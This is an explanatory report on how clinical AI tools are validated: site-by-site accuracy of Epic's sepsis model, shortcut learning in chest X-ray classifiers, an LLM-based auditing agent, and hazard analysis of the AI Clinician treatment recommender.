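| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters left out because of the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
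| Sensitivity for sepsis in the next four hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Scores above the threshold for each correct one, next four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Because all four sites had tuned version 2, their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned version at three hospitals around Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint). This suggests much of the gain comes from the new design, although the patients were different from those at the four sites.

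At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 encounters involve sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them (a sensitivity of 60%). It also flags 163 of the 959 encounters without sepsis (a specificity of 83%), so the PPV is 25 out of 188, or 13%. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, but the PPV was higher because the model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. With MetroHealth's incidence and Michigan's specificity, the PPV would have been about 6%.

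The thresholds differ so much that copying one from another hospital could be dangerous. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have lost the alert for every septic patient whose highest score was between 14 and 36. If that had cut sensitivity to 35%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the alerts would have covered 471 of Michigan's 1,345 septic encounters instead of 807. Staff would have seen fewer false alarms and might have thought the system had improved. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have caught more cases but raised many more false alarms.

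According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2 and expects hospitals to choose their own after testing it. In the four-site study, that threshold would have caught less than 60% of septic encounters at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

A single threshold can also work differently for different age groups within one hospital. Tuttle and colleagues found that a threshold of 25 had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 99% in patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% in those over 69. The alert missed most of the younger patients with sepsis and gave a false alarm for about a third of the older patients without it.

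### Why the accuracy varies

The model did worst at the sites with the sickest patients. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, while Emory included community hospitals and MetroHealth is a public safety-net hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern for version 1 in a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. That version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

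A hospital's mix of patients can also change the AUROC, even when the score is equally good at separating one sick patient from another. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were people who visited an emergency department and went home. Most of them are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. It was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC in the four-site study, 0.92, but it also had many short visits, with a median length of about five hours. For a patient who has been in a ward for a week, the score may still work no better there than at Michigan.

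### The first hour without a blood count

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because it found in its own tests that these scores varied too much. This is an unusually explicit statement of when a model should not be used.

Wong and colleagues followed the advice. They deleted those scores and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. The share of septic encounters removed ranged from 9.8% at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan. The reported sensitivity of 60% applies only to the remaining patients. If the excluded patients are counted as having had no usable warning from the score, sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory.

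Those lower figures probably overstate the harm, because doctors may recognise sepsis without help in someone who is that ill on arrival. But the figures also show that the model's coverage depends partly on how fast a hospital takes and processes blood, so two hospitals with the same model and the same kinds of patients could have different gaps in coverage.

The researchers could delete the unreliable scores afterwards, but a nurse who sees a low score 20 minutes after a patient arrives can disregard it only if she knows the rule and checks for a blood count. A hospital could hide the score until the blood count result arrives or the hour is over, or show next to it why it is unreliable.

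### Accuracy over a whole stay and over the next four hours

Most published figures for the model measure its accuracy over whole encounters. In the four-site study, a septic encounter counted as a success if the score crossed the threshold at any time before the sepsis began, even days earlier. That may be enough for adding a patient to a watch list, but a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon.

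Wong and colleagues therefore also judged each 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. Michigan's threshold caught 60% of septic encounters, but only 25% of the scores from the four hours before sepsis began exceeded it. For every score above the threshold that was followed by sepsis within four hours, 68 were not. At Emory, the best site on this measure, the figure was 23. Staff would be interrupted less often than these numbers suggest, because a score that stays high for an hour counts four times but need not cause four alerts.

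Tuttle and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 31,951 stays. Judged by stay, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. Judged hour by hour on predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, it had an average AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the per-stay method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients who develop sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores a false alarm two days earlier. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but these patients tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

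Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to 0.84 over the next eight hours. Their model was tuned and Tuttle's was not, but the way accuracy was calculated probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time, so the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival did not raise the model's measured accuracy.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to limit alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues recommend this after finding that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though not the share that were false. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often silenced a later alert that would have been correct. Their result comes from one health system with an untuned model, but a hospital should check which alerts its silencing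 rule removes as well as how many.

### The 2026 meta-analysis and Epic's reply

Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled external validations of five Epic tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, they found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. The averages for the other four tools ranged from 0.62, for predicting missed appointments, to 0.79, for predicting deterioration on the ward. The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures.

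Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies tested first-generation models. It pointed to the four-site validation of version 2 and said that the call for local testing matched its own advice to customers. This reply is reasonable for hospitals that have switched to version 2, but it is of little use to the hundred or more organisations that were still using version 1 in 2025. The version 2 validation also found large differences between sites. The average of 0.65 combines different definitions of sepsis and different kinds of hospital, so no hospital should take it as a forecast of its own result.

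### What local validation can establish, and what it costs

A hospital can test the model on its own patients to find out how well the score ranks them, which threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms, and where the score works badly. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

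The test is most trustworthy when the score is hidden from clinicians, as it was there. A visible alert may prompt them to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine who meets the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert could look correct because of the orders it prompted. Clinicians could see the alerts at all four sites in the 2026 study. Sepsis rates did not change after version 2 replaced version 1, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this effect, because staff had already been working with version 1's alerts.

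Even a good silent test cannot show that patients will benefit. In an earlier study in MetroHealth's emergency department, patients whose clinicians could see the sepsis warning received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The study predates Epic's version 2, so a score that ranks patients poorly in some hospitals may still help in one where staff act on it quickly. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced an alert. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study compared periods before and after the change and relied on billing codes, so the drop may only reflect staff recording more mild cases.

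The main obstacle for a small hospital trying to measure the model's sensitivity is a shortage of sepsis cases. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, but only 102 involved sepsis, or about 51 per hospital. With that many cases and a true sensitivity of 60%, chance alone could produce a measured value from about 47% to 73%. After a full year, the range would still be about 51% to 69%. Michigan's four months of data gave a range of 57% to 62%.

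Tuning the model locally would be even harder. At that rate, one small hospital would need about 20 years to collect the 250,000 encounters that Mass General Brigham used. Fewer might be enough, but Dutta and colleagues did not test how few. The hospital would also need staff who can match the model's inputs to local data, extract the scores and check a sample of records by hand. A small hospital that belongs to a larger group can share a model and staff, as these two did. An independent hospital could use the untuned version and combine its test results with those of similar hospitals, but a threshold that suits them as a group may not suit its own patients.

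## Chest X-ray classifiers: testing for reliance on the wrong signals

Pooling data from several hospitals can make a model look more accurate than it is at any one of them. An image classifier learns whatever patterns in its training images go with the diagnosis, and some of those patterns come from the hospital or the scanner. If pneumonia is far more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, a classifier can guess well just by recognising the hospital. Researchers call relying on such patterns shortcut learning. A classifier that has learned a shortcut can do well on new X-rays from the same hospitals and fail elsewhere.

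### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network for testing only. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table gives the AUROC of each version of the model.

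| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set but no more than 0.805 at either hospital alone. This can happen because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the combined set, nearly three-quarters of the pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it (calculated from the published figures). A model can rank those pairs correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. When the researchers ignored the X-rays and scored every patient by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital, the AUROC was 0.861.

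They trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that staff place on the patient to mark left or right, which often differed between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

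A controlled experiment provides the best evidence that the pneumonia model used this information. The researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on patients from Indiana.

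The plain comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, so different labels may explain some of the drop in accuracy. The NIH model scored 0.725 on Indiana's X-rays, which is not significantly worse than its 0.750 on the NIH's own, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.644 to 0.807.

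A model developed for a single hospital can still rely on the wrong signals. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%).

### COVID-19 models that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, many developers collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other patients from another. Any difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach by combining 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites with 112,120 NIH images. They built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain and expected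 it to contain fewer shortcuts.

Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 in one case and 0.70 in the other. It fell as much for simpler networks. The drop was also as large for the original models when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infections that don't show on X-rays are unlikely to have caused it.

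The researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the prediction more. The other patient's prediction fell more than it did with any random patch, though it stayed above 98%. The researchers swapped markers in only one pair of images, but the test showed that the marker changed the prediction, whereas a saliency map can only suggest such an effect.

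These models probably put few patients at risk. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science department (Allen School, 2021) that the models' clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

Other COVID-19 classifiers have done better at new sites. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82 on four test sets with different patients and scanner makers. However, the model's sensitivity at a fixed cut-off was only about 50%, so it missed about half the cases despite performing consistently across sites.

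Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

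### Testing at hospitals the model has never seen

After training, a developer can start by validating the model at several outside hospitals. The developer should keep the cut-off fixed and calculate sensitivity and specificity for each site, because a pooled AUROC can hide the problem Zech and colleagues found. The model is also worth testing on a second set of patients from the original institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 model's AUROC was 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. The two sets covered overlapping periods, but the second ended almost a year later.

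In recent tests, chest X-ray classifiers have fairly consistently kept their high sensitivity at new sites but lost specificity. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found this pattern when it compared several network designs across public datasets, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of network. Measures that take into account false alarms among flagged patients fell much more than AUROC did. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, likewise found sensitivity above 85% in most external tests but losses of up to 24% in specificity. A hospital that installs such a model would therefore notice the extra false alarms first, and alert fatigue could then lead clinicians to miss some of the true ones.

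Larger models with broader training still rely on shortcuts. One well-known example is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Because many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse and miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) investigates this in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. It also cites a test of several related models that found a similar reliance on drains, and poor calibration in all of them.

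An external test cannot reveal a shortcut that works equally well at the original and new sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both sites, a model could gain accuracy at the new one just by recognising men. Developers have to change the images to detect this.

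### Changing one factor at a time

A developer can take X-rays with known diagnoses, alter one property by measured amounts, and plot sensitivity and specificity at each step. Exposure, noise, rotation and the patient's position in the frame are easy to simulate. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% on unaltered images, 89% when they are 10% darker, 86% at 20% and 71% at 30%. If the hospital needs at least 85%, the failure boundary for darkness lies between 20% and 30%, and the developer can test that range more finely. The average over all the altered images, 82%, would not show where sensitivity falls below 85%.

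The developer should plot a separate curve for specificity, because an alteration can make the classifier flag nearly everyone, and sensitivity would still be high. The developer should also test some alterations together, because an image that is both slightly dark and slightly rotated may cause errors that neither change causes alone.

A change of scanner is harder to simulate than a change of exposure, because two models of scanner differ in many ways at once. Developers can instead compare real X-rays from both scanners, matched for the patients' diagnosis, age, department and severity of illness. Without matching, a difference in accuracy might come from the patients rather than the scanners. To test a suspected shortcut, such as a marker or a drain, the developer needs to add or remove that object in the image and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, as DeGrave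 and colleagues did.

### Finding a subgroup that fails

Accuracy may be poor for some patients even when the images are unaltered. Developers can calculate error rates by age, sex, scanner, department and disease, then look through the errors for anything the records do not capture. For example, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a trial protocol, reports that in a test on 1,092 outside X-rays, sensitivity was 100% for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) but 55% for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air.

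In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used earlier discharge summaries to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray, then grouped patients by that estimate. Models tended to do worse on patients who were already likely to have the finding. These patients are harder to tell apart by eye, and doctors have good reason to X-ray them.

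An invented example shows how easily a pooled figure can hide a failure. A developer tests a classifier on 10,000 X-rays, 300 of which show a collapsed lung:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Number | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 280 | 266 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| All | 300 | 279 | 93% |

The classifier's overall sensitivity is 93%, but it detected only 13 of the 20 cases in patients without a drain, who most need the alert. Twenty cases are too few to establish that its sensitivity is inadequate for these patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so a hospital that requires 80% could not rule out that the classifier meets its standard.

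The number of cases needed depends on the required sensitivity, *p*₀, and the true one, *p*₁. For an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

With 0.80 and 0.65, this gives 63 patients. To measure the 65% to within five percentage points, the developer would need about 350. At 20 such patients per 10,000 X-rays, a random sample would need 31,500 X-rays to include 63 of them, and 175,000 to include 350. Searching hospital records for untreated collapsed lungs takes far less work. The patients found this way can be used to measure sensitivity, but measuring specificity requires a separate sample of patients without the condition.

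Small tests often miss real differences. The trial protocol describes a check on 30 new cases that found no statistically significant differences, but a test that small would miss all but very large ones. Searching many subgroups, by contrast, can turn up differences that aren't real. If a developer tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level and the classifier is equally good in all of them, about five will appear to differ. A developer who finds a failure this way therefore needs to confirm it on new patients.

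### Retraining with different random seeds

A training program typically starts with random numbers in at least part of the network and shows it the examples in random order. A starting value called the seed determines both. Two runs with different seeds can produce models that score the same on familiar data but behave differently on other data. DeGrave's team therefore trained and audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

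Across their repeated runs of one design, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.006 on familiar sources and 0.04 on the other dataset. Some of this variation arose because each run used a newly drawn set of training patients. A developer who trained only one model could easily have got an external AUROC of 0.72 or 0.80 and taken it as typical of the method.

Developers can use this variation by training several models, running the same stress tests on each and keeping the one that performs best. If they choose the model using data from an outside hospital, that hospital no longer counts as unseen, so they need to reserve data from another hospital for the final test.

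### ModelAuditor

All these tests take time and expertise. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which automates some of them. It is built on a large language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can replace with another. The user supplies an image classifier and some sample images, and describes where the classifier will be used. Two copies of the language model then debate which accuracy measures to use and which of 22 image changes to simulate, including changes in brightness, rotation, blur and compression. The software applies the chosen changes to a sample of the images, and the language model writes a report on likely failures and suggests how to retrain the classifier. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

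The developers audited a leading melanoma classifier for use with smartphone photos in rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness reduced its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The report described this as missing "every third melanoma", but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half. A clinic that read only the text would have underestimated the danger, so users need to check the text against the numbers. The classifier also did worse on an outside set of skin photographs, as expected from the audit, but those photographs differed in lighting, framing and background at the same time, so the result cannot confirm each predicted cause separately.

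The developers also tested the advice to retrain with altered images included in the training data. They compared this with training on unaltered images and with using AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations designed for ordinary photographs. They tested each model on images from a source not used in its training. The table shows results for two of the four network designs, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

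| Test on an unseen source | Network | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue slides (balanced accuracy) | ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| | ViT | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Chest X-ray findings (AUROC) | ResNet-50 | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| | ViT | 0.718 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| Skin lesions (AUROC) | ResNet-50 | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| | ViT | 0.801 | 0.685 | 0.802 |

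The tailored advice clearly helped with skin lesions, where AutoAugment made three of the four networks worse. On chest X-rays, the advice was barely better than AutoAugment, raising AUROC by 0.001 to 0.007 across the four networks. Most of the benefit there came from using altered images at all.

ModelAuditor would probably not have exposed the shortcuts in the pneumonia or COVID-19 models. The changes it simulates affect the whole image or erase a random part of it. It cannot swap a marker, add a chest drain or change how common pneumonia is at each hospital. A model that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from could keep its high accuracy through every simulated change in brightness. *RoentMod* (2025) targets this problem more directly, using synthetic modifications of chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

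### Changes that nobody tested

Developers can test only for changes they have thought of. Zech and colleagues discovered that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed only when they looked through the images afterwards. Kuhn and Buettner accept that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete.

Tests at unseen hospitals partly answer this objection, because each hospital introduces changes that nobody listed. But a classifier that passes at three randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 63% of hospitals, at the 95% confidence level. After ten passes the limit is 26%, and after 30 it is about 10%. The real uncertainty is larger, because developers rarely choose hospitals at random, and those that agree to a test may have better equipment and records than the rest.

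Developers can also limit their claims to the conditions they tested. If they tested a classifier on two makes of scanner and on exposures up to 20% darker than normal, they can define its domain coverage as those scanners and exposures, and require a new test before anyone uses it with a third make. Hazard analysis can help them decide which changes to test first, and a detector that rejects unfamiliar images can catch some inputs outside the tested range.

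Hospitals need monitoring to catch changes that appear after release. Software can track whether the images or the classifier's outputs are drifting, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. But *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* cites a large series of real chest X-rays in which these drift signals could change differently from the classifier's accuracy. A hospital that relies on them alone could investigate harmless changes and miss harmful ones, so it also has to regularly compare a sample of the classifier's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

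## The AI Clinician: listing hazards before a treatment recommender is used

A developer can compare an X-ray classifier's answer with a confirmed diagnosis. Treatment advice is harder to check, because nobody can know how the same patient would have done on a different dose. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe a system that gives such advice to doctors in intensive care.

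Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors usually give fluid through a drip first. If the pressure stays low, they add a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Specialists still disagree about the target and about how much of each treatment to use. Every four hours, the AI Clinician recommends a dose of each.

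### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the largest total reward. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital into four-hour blocks. A clustering procedure then sorted the blocks into 750 states, grouping those with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. The developers also sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, from none to high, which gave 25 combinations.

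The program counted how often each combination moved patients from one state to another. A patient who survived for 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who died earned −100. The program could then calculate the value of any treatment in any state:

Value of a treatment = sum over possible next states of: probability of that state × [reward on reaching it + 0.99 × value of the best treatment there]

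The program repeated the calculation until its recommendations stopped changing. As a precaution, the developers removed any transition between states that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program would choose only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

The developers tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Doctors gave patients a vasopressor 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician recommended one 30% of the time. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's treatment and 56.9 for the doctors'.

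### Why the records cannot score advice that nobody followed

No patient in those records received treatment on the AI Clinician's advice. If it recommends a vasopressor and the doctor gave none, the record contains only the outcome of giving none. The developers therefore had to rely on patients whose treatment happened to agree with the recommendations. Importance sampling does this by giving each patient a weight:

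Weight = product over all decisions of: (probability that the system gives this dose ÷ probability that doctors give it)

If the system always recommends its first choice, a patient's weight becomes zero when the doctor disagrees with it even once. Suppose doctors agree with it half the time, independently at each decision. The chance that they agree throughout is 1 in 16 for a patient with four decisions, but only 1 in 8,192 for a patient with 13. As a result, few patients have any weight, and most of those who do had short stays.

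Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, measured the effect in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), using a similar model and records from the same hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. The AI Clinician's developers reduced this problem by assuming that the system would follow its recommendation 99% of the time, so that patients who received something else still counted a little. But if the other 24 dose combinations share the remaining 1% equally, a patient's weight falls by a factor of about 1,200 each time the patient received a combination that the system didn't recommend and that doctors gave half the time.

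The patients who remain in the calculation can also be unusually healthy. When Gottesman and colleagues scored a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, one method ranked it above the doctors and the trained model. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards the score, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a similar risk with a system that withholds treatment from critically ill patients. Doctors rarely do that, so the calculation would leave out most of the deaths and the score would look excellent.

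Critics pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs also scored well on the AI Clinician's evaluation. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this score came from the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician could not be scoring well for the same reason because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They showed that the two policies differ, but also conceded that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had, so there was little evidence about what the advice would do.

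The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern with their own model, but they also saw it when they replaced the model's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to agree best with the treatment survivors received.

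Their trained models also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so the program calculated that minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried on them, might be better. Developers can't rely on an evaluation to catch such advice if it can also score that advice highly. They have to decide beforehand what dangerous advice would look like and then search for it.

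### Four hazardous situations

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) listed hazards for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included some of the AI Clinician's original developers, used a method called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Developers who use AMLAS first identify hazards in the setting where people will use the system, then turn them into requirements they can test the model against. If the model falls short, they change it and test it again.

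The researchers used expert opinion and published studies to choose four situations that covered too little and too much of each treatment. They counted how often doctors in the Boston records had taken the hazardous action and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended it. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures are in mmHg.

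| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | How often doctors took it | AI Clinician compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) | Less often |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) | Less often |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) | No significant difference |
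| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) | Less often |

Doctors have no agreed cut-offs for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. Their statistical test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the differences are less certain than the test suggests.

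It is also unclear how many of the doctors' decisions were mistakes. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill in other respects, so their doctors may have judged treatment unnecessary. Festor and colleagues accept that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. A doctor may also raise blood pressure deliberately, for example after some kinds of bleeding around the brain. If the doctors had good reasons that are not in the records, recommending these actions less often than the doctors took them would not always be safer.

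### Retraining with penalties

The researchers then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they had found by trial and error was enough to change its recommendations. The new version recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure.

Across 984,269 data points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929. The retrained total is 12% below the doctors'. (The doctors' counts in the table add up to 22,489. Decisions that fit two situations, or a misprint, could explain the difference.)

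These totals don't show how much of the first hazard remains. Festor and colleagues report that the retrained version chose the hazardous action less often than doctors in the other three situations. Even if it had matched the doctors' rate, those situations would account for only 6,859 of its 18,929 hazardous recommendations. At least 12,070 would have to come from patients with a mean arterial pressure below 55, so the system would still leave them with little or no treatment at least 41% of the time.

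Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance. They estimated values of 99.5 for the original version, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If they used the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that almost everyone survived and 0 that about half the patients died. In the Boston records, 19% of patients died within 90 days, so neither number is a believable forecast of survival. The evidence that the system became safer is more direct, but it covers only the four hazards the researchers had penalised. They name other hazards they did not test, such as giving large amounts of fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure.

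The researchers also left out the part of AMLAS on testing a system where people will use it. The developers have always said that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. They have since used anonymised records to show its recommendations to off-duty doctors, and Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run it at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. A copy of the trial's registration retrieved in June 2026 listed its status as unknown and its last update as February 2023.

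### Failure mode and effects analysis

The four situations concern only the final recommendation, but a system can also go wrong when it collects data or displays a dose. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way of searching the whole process. A team lists every step and writes down how it could fail, what would happen to the patient, what would cause the failure and how someone would detect it. The team then ranks the failures to decide which to deal with first. Here are four possible rows for a sepsis recommender:

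| Step and failure | Type | Effect | Cause | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a dose: the system recommends almost no treatment for a very ill patient | Inherent | Low blood pressure continues and organs fail | The records include few very ill patients who went untreated, and many treated ones died | Before release, count recommendations that match a list of hazardous situations |
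| Assessing fluid needs: the system recommends more fluid for a waterlogged patient | Inherent | Fluid builds up in the lungs and other tissues | The model lacks information that a doctor gets by looking at the patient | Examine the patient before following the advice |
| Importing drug records: the software misses a vasopressor that the patient is already receiving | Implementation | The recommendation rests on the wrong treatment history | The hospital's name for the drug is missing from the software's list | Report every unrecognised name and compare the list with pharmacy records |
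| Displaying the dose: a nurse enters a four-hour volume as an hourly rate | Implementation | The patient gets four times the intended fluid | The hospital's screen omits the time period | Try the display with test patients and set a limit on the pump |

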